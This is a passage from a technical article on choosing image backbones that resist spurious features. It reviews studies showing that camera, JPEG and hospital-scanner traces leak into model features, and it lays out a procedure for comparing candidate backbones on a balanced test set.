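Pareto-optimality is weak evidence here that a model is a good choice. The last model in the table is Pareto-optimal even though it misclassifies more than half of its worst UrbanCars group. It scores 1.2 points higher than the CLIP ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels on CelebA but 29.6 points lower on UrbanCars. The SigLIP2 ViT-g/16 at 256 pixels is Pareto-optimal only because it beats the 384-pixel version by 0.1 points on CelebA, which is well within sampling error.

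The top-20 list is more useful for making a shortlist. If the two rankings were unrelated, about two models would appear in both top 20s by chance, so the six that do suggest some real overlap. The order within the list means little, because the first and last of the six differ by only 10 of 125 images on UrbanCars. The highest scores among 194 models are also partly due to luck.

Sarridis and colleagues note that the Pareto-optimal models all have curated or very large training data, along with small patches, high resolution or both. But some models with these traits still perform poorly. A MetaCLIP2 ViT-bigG has curated data, 14-pixel patches and 378-pixel images, and its ImageNet accuracy is within 0.1 points of the first model in the table, yet its UrbanCars WGA was only 31.2%. A shortlist should therefore name specific checkpoints that did well, rather than include any model with these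 traits.

All of these are zero-shot scores, so they are a poor guide for someone who plans to train a linear probe.

### Camera and processing traces

A public ranking is most useful when the benchmark's spurious feature resembles the one in the real task. The real task's spurious feature may be invisible to the eye. For example, a factory might photograph most defective parts with one phone and most good parts with another. Each phone leaves slight traces in the pixels, and a classifier could learn to recognize the phone instead of the defect.

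Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025) tested whether the features of 47 frozen backbones reveal how an image was processed. They compressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet images with randomly chosen settings, then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the features. The best image-text models exceeded 80% accuracy for JPEG compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing. Chance accuracy was 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

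The test for camera traces used 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data. The central 95% of each was masked so that the classifier couldn't easily infer the camera from the subject. With every image-text model, the classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. With self-supervised models, the classifier never exceeded 30%.

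Overall, image-text models were the most sensitive to these traces and self-supervised models the least. Supervised models fell in between, with ConvNeXts near the top. The three types overlap, though. Ramos and colleagues also measured, on unmasked photographs, how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or other:

| Backbone | Pretraining | Neighbours from the same camera type |
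|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1% |

CLIP stands out, but SigLIP is less than a point above the self-supervised MoCo v3. The pretraining objective alone is therefore not enough to accept or reject a backbone.

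The traces affect predictions mainly when they correlate with the class. Ramos and colleagues showed this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the class of the most similar training images. In one set-up, training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other classes had a different one. In the other set-up, this was reversed. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much the setting interferes:

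$$\Delta = \left| A_{\text{same class, same setting}} - A_{\text{other classes, same setting}} \right|$$

JPEG compression interfered most, and image-text models were again the most affected. When the settings varied at random across the training images, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images shared one setting. A mixture of cameras or file formats is therefore a minor problem unless it correlates with the class.

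Real cameras had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each backbone could match the two photographs of the same scene. Accuracy was always lower when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the query, and one near-perfect score fell below 85%.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that backbones learn these cues during pretraining because the cues help to predict the labels or captions. In a large set of web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

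They tested the idea by recompressing the ImageNet training set. Each class had its own JPEG setting, and they varied the probability that an image received its class's setting instead of a random one. As that probability rose, a ResNet-50 trained on the images encoded the JPEG setting more strongly, and the setting interfered more with its predictions. Its features also became more informative about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the experiment hadn't manipulated. In a second experiment, they trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million image-text pairs. Stronger correlation between camera data and caption topics again led to more interference.

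Pretraining datasets rank differently on these invisible cues than on visible ones. Stojnić and colleagues compared four architectures pretrained on ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-1k, and the ImageNet-21k versions were more sensitive to camera and processing traces. But on Spurious ImageNet, ImageNet-21k pretraining generally helped. The training recipes differed slightly between versions, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a backbone insensitive to visible cues, such as bird feeders, is also insensitive to camera traces.

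Stojnić and colleagues say it is still unclear how strongly this sensitivity affects downstream tasks. Their tests use nearest neighbours and image matching, and a trained classifier might give the traces less weight.

### Hospital and scanner traces

Pathology has more direct evidence of effects on trained classifiers. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue, and many new AI tools for this work start from a backbone pretrained on microscope images. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer images, its staining becomes a spurious feature.

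De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology backbones and introduced a robustness index. The index compares how often an image's nearest neighbours share its tissue or cancer type with how often they share its hospital. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) describes it as a ratio of two counts. For image $i$ with class $y_i$, hospital $c_i$ and $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(i)$, this is

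$$\mathrm{RI}_k(i) = \frac{\left|\{j \in N_k(i) : y_j = y_i\}\right|}{\left|\{j \in N_k(i) : c_j = c_i\}\right|}$$

If 18 of 25 neighbours show the same tissue and 20 come from the same hospital, the index is 0.9. A value above 1 means that biology influences which images are close together more than the hospital does.

Only one of the ten backbones exceeded 1, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, identifies it as Virchow2. According to the same paper, a classifier could predict the hospital from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten. De Jong and colleagues also traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other classes from the same hospital.

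The ratio depends on the composition of the dataset as well as on the backbone. With two equally common tissue types and five equally common hospitals, randomly chosen neighbours would share the tissue type half the time and the hospital a fifth of the time, so the index would be about 2.5 even for features that carry no information. Scores are therefore comparable only between backbones tested on the same images.

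PathoROB, a larger benchmark, covers 20 backbones and about 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it, reports that the backbones' features identified a patch's hospital of origin with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

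According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, PathoROB's robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. This index evidently uses a different scale from the earlier one, on which Virchow2 scored above 1. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with image-text models. Robustness and the amount of training data had a correlation of 0.692. However, according to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), several studies found that hospital and scanner outweigh biology in the features, however much training data was used. More data seems to help, but even the largest pathology datasets haven't removed the problem.

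The good results for image-text models are surprising, since these models were the most sensitive to cameras in ordinary photographs. One possible explanation is that pathology reports describe the disease and may have little connection to the staining. Self-supervised training often rewards a network for matching two views of one image, and Stojnić and colleagues point out that camera traces can help with this. Stain and scanner traces could help in the same way, because both views of a tissue image would share them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but the results still show that a ranking from ordinary photographs may not hold in a specialized field.

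Backbone rankings are fairly stable within pathology. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 backbones with a different robustness measure on three benchmarks and found a correlation of about 0.90 between the rankings. A public ranking is therefore more trustworthy when it tests for the same kind of spurious feature as the real task.

*Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested classifiers built on ten backbones, using images from hospitals and scanners not seen in training. All ten classifiers still performed well at deciding whether a slide contains a tumour, with Virchow2 first, followed by CONCH and UNI2-h. Performance clearly dropped when the classifiers sorted small patches into several tissue types. Virchow2 and UNI2-h were the most robust on this task, and the performance of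 Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 fell the most.

Ordinary cross-validation hid this drop because it puts images from all hospitals in both the training and test data, so a classifier can benefit from recognizing the hospital. BIFOLD's account also shows that Phikon-v2's features grouped mainly by hospital, which fits its poor result, while Virchow2's grouped mainly by whether the tissue was cancerous.

### A selection procedure

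Public scores can narrow the choice, but the final comparison has to use the engineer's own task. Suppose a laboratory wants to detect tumours and most of its tumour images come from hospital A, while most of its normal images come from hospital B. The following steps would take it from a long list of backbones to one:

1. **Make a shortlist.** Four to six candidates are usually enough if they differ in pretraining data and objective. Include the most accurate one that fits the computing budget, and at least one that did well on a benchmark with a similar spurious feature. For a suspected camera cue, add a self-supervised backbone such as DINOv2. For tissue images, Virchow2 is an obvious candidate.

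2. **Name the suspected spurious feature.** List everything that could differ between the classes in how people collected the images: place, date, device, file format, background. Then count how often each value occurs with each class. Cramér's V, which Stojnić and colleagues used, turns such a table into a number from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association):

   $$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(\min(r, c) - 1)}}$$

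Here $n$ is the number of images, $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of rows and columns, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared statistic. If 900 of 1,000 tumour images come from hospital A and 900 of 1,000 normal images come from hospital B, $V$ is 0.8. For the Waterbirds training set, $V$ is 0.87.

3. **Collect a small test set that breaks the correlation.** The laboratory needs tumour and normal images from both hospitals, which makes four groups. With 200 test images per group, the standard error at 85% accuracy is about 2.5 points. The correction in step 5 needs further images, and about 130 per group were enough for DFR on Waterbirds. Images from one patient should never appear in both sets.

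4. **Score every candidate with the same head.** Follow the same test protocol for all of them, and record the accuracy of each group. If the plan is to fine-tune the backbone, fine-tune it in the test as well.

5. **Apply a cheap correction to the last layer.** DFR is a good default because it takes little time per candidate.

6. **Compare the candidates again.** Choose by the score for the version that will actually go into use.

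In step 3, paired images make the test more sensitive. The laboratory could scan the same slides on both hospitals' scanners and count how many predictions change. The tissue is identical, so a changed prediction must come from the scan. This wouldn't reveal reliance on staining, because the stain is the same in both scans.

The test set covers only hospitals A and B. If the classifier will also be used elsewhere, the laboratory should add test images from a third hospital and keep them out of all training and tuning. If the laboratory can't find enough images for a group, such as healthy patients with a chest drain, it can't measure accuracy for that group and should say so when it reports the results.

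Another useful check is to train a linear classifier to predict the hospital from each candidate's features, as in s-DFR. If the classifier does no better than guessing, a linear head on those features has little information about the hospital to use.

The second comparison can change the decision. These results are invented:

| Backbone | Average accuracy | WGA, linear probe | WGA after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
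| A | 96% | 58% | 88% |
| B | 94% | 74% | 87% |
| C | 91% | 70% | 78% |

Without a correction, B is the best choice, and picking the backbone with the highest average accuracy instead would lower WGA by 16 points. After DFR, A and B differ by one point, or two images out of 200, so they are effectively tied and the laboratory could choose A for its higher average accuracy. B would be safer if the laboratory suspects other spurious features that its balanced set doesn't cover, because B was less affected before the correction, though this may not hold for other cues. C starts close behind B but gains the least from DFR, which suggests that its features separate tumour from normal tissue less well.

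Other corrections may suit camera and hospital cues better. Stojnić and colleagues train a linear layer that transforms the features of a frozen backbone. They also train a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed features. The layer is trained to make that prediction difficult, keep the features close to the originals, and push apart images that share a setting. On seven types of backbone, this reduced sensitivity to JPEG settings and to other processing and camera traces, with no loss in ordinary nearest-neighbour accuracy. It often improved accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet, especially for the most sensitive backbones, but sometimes lowered it for DINOv2.

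Mengliang Zhang (2025) used a similar adversarial adaptor on pathology backbones. The adaptor reduced the hospital information in the features and largely preserved accuracy in classifying disease.

Fine-tuning the whole backbone for robustness takes more compute. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning raised PathoROB's index for every backbone tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores converged towards about 0.9, so the choice of backbone mattered less afterwards. The share of neighbours with the same tissue class fell slightly on one dataset, which is a reason to check ordinary accuracy too.

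*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied a similar approach to ten models. Its corrected version of Phikon-v2 is called Phaet, and its corrected version of Midnight-12k is called Mascaret. A shortlist can include both the original and the corrected version of a model. The developers of these methods ran the tests themselves, so the laboratory should still score the corrected versions on its own images.

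### Missing group labels

Group labels are often easier to get than they seem. The procedure needs them only for the balanced set, which is about 1,300 images in the example above. Two people could label a visible cue in that many images within a few days. If the cue is the camera or hospital, the label may already be in the file's metadata or folder name. Many public datasets no longer include camera data, so it is best to save this information when collecting the images.

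Engineers can also create labels for some cues. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet pictures with known JPEG settings, so they didn't need to know the original settings. Engineers can use the same approach as a test by saving every test image in two formats, running both versions through the classifier and counting the changed predictions. Stojnić and colleagues' correction for JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to cameras, so it is worth trying even when nobody knows which camera took each picture.

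If the spurious feature is unknown, it can help to train a linear probe on each candidate, collect the held-out images that the probe misclassifies with high confidence, and look for something they share within each class. Sorting these errors by any available metadata also helps, because a shared scanner or compression setting would be harder to spot in the images than waterbirds photographed in front of trees.

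Several mitigation methods automate part of this search. Izmailov and colleagues list methods that identify likely minority examples, train several classifiers to use different features, or need group labels for only some of the data. Methods that infer the rare groups from a classifier's errors, such as PPA, need training data that contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. If all the tumour images and none of the others came from hospital A, a classifier that recognized only the hospital would make no errors on the training set, so there would be no rare group to find.

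Inferred groups are riskier for comparing backbones than for training a classifier. If the laboratory defines the hard group by backbone A's errors, A will look worse than B and C on that group even if all three are equally robust. CounterAnimal and Spurious ImageNet may have a similar bias. It would be fairer to find the groups with a model that isn't on the shortlist, then have people check the labels before scoring the candidates.

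Without group labels, the laboratory can still compare worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that it worked well for choosing a class-balancing method, but they didn't use it to choose between backbones. It would miss a backbone's failure on tumours from hospital B if those tumours are only a small share of the tumour images. In the example, they make up 10%, so getting every one wrong would lower accuracy on tumours by at most 10 points.
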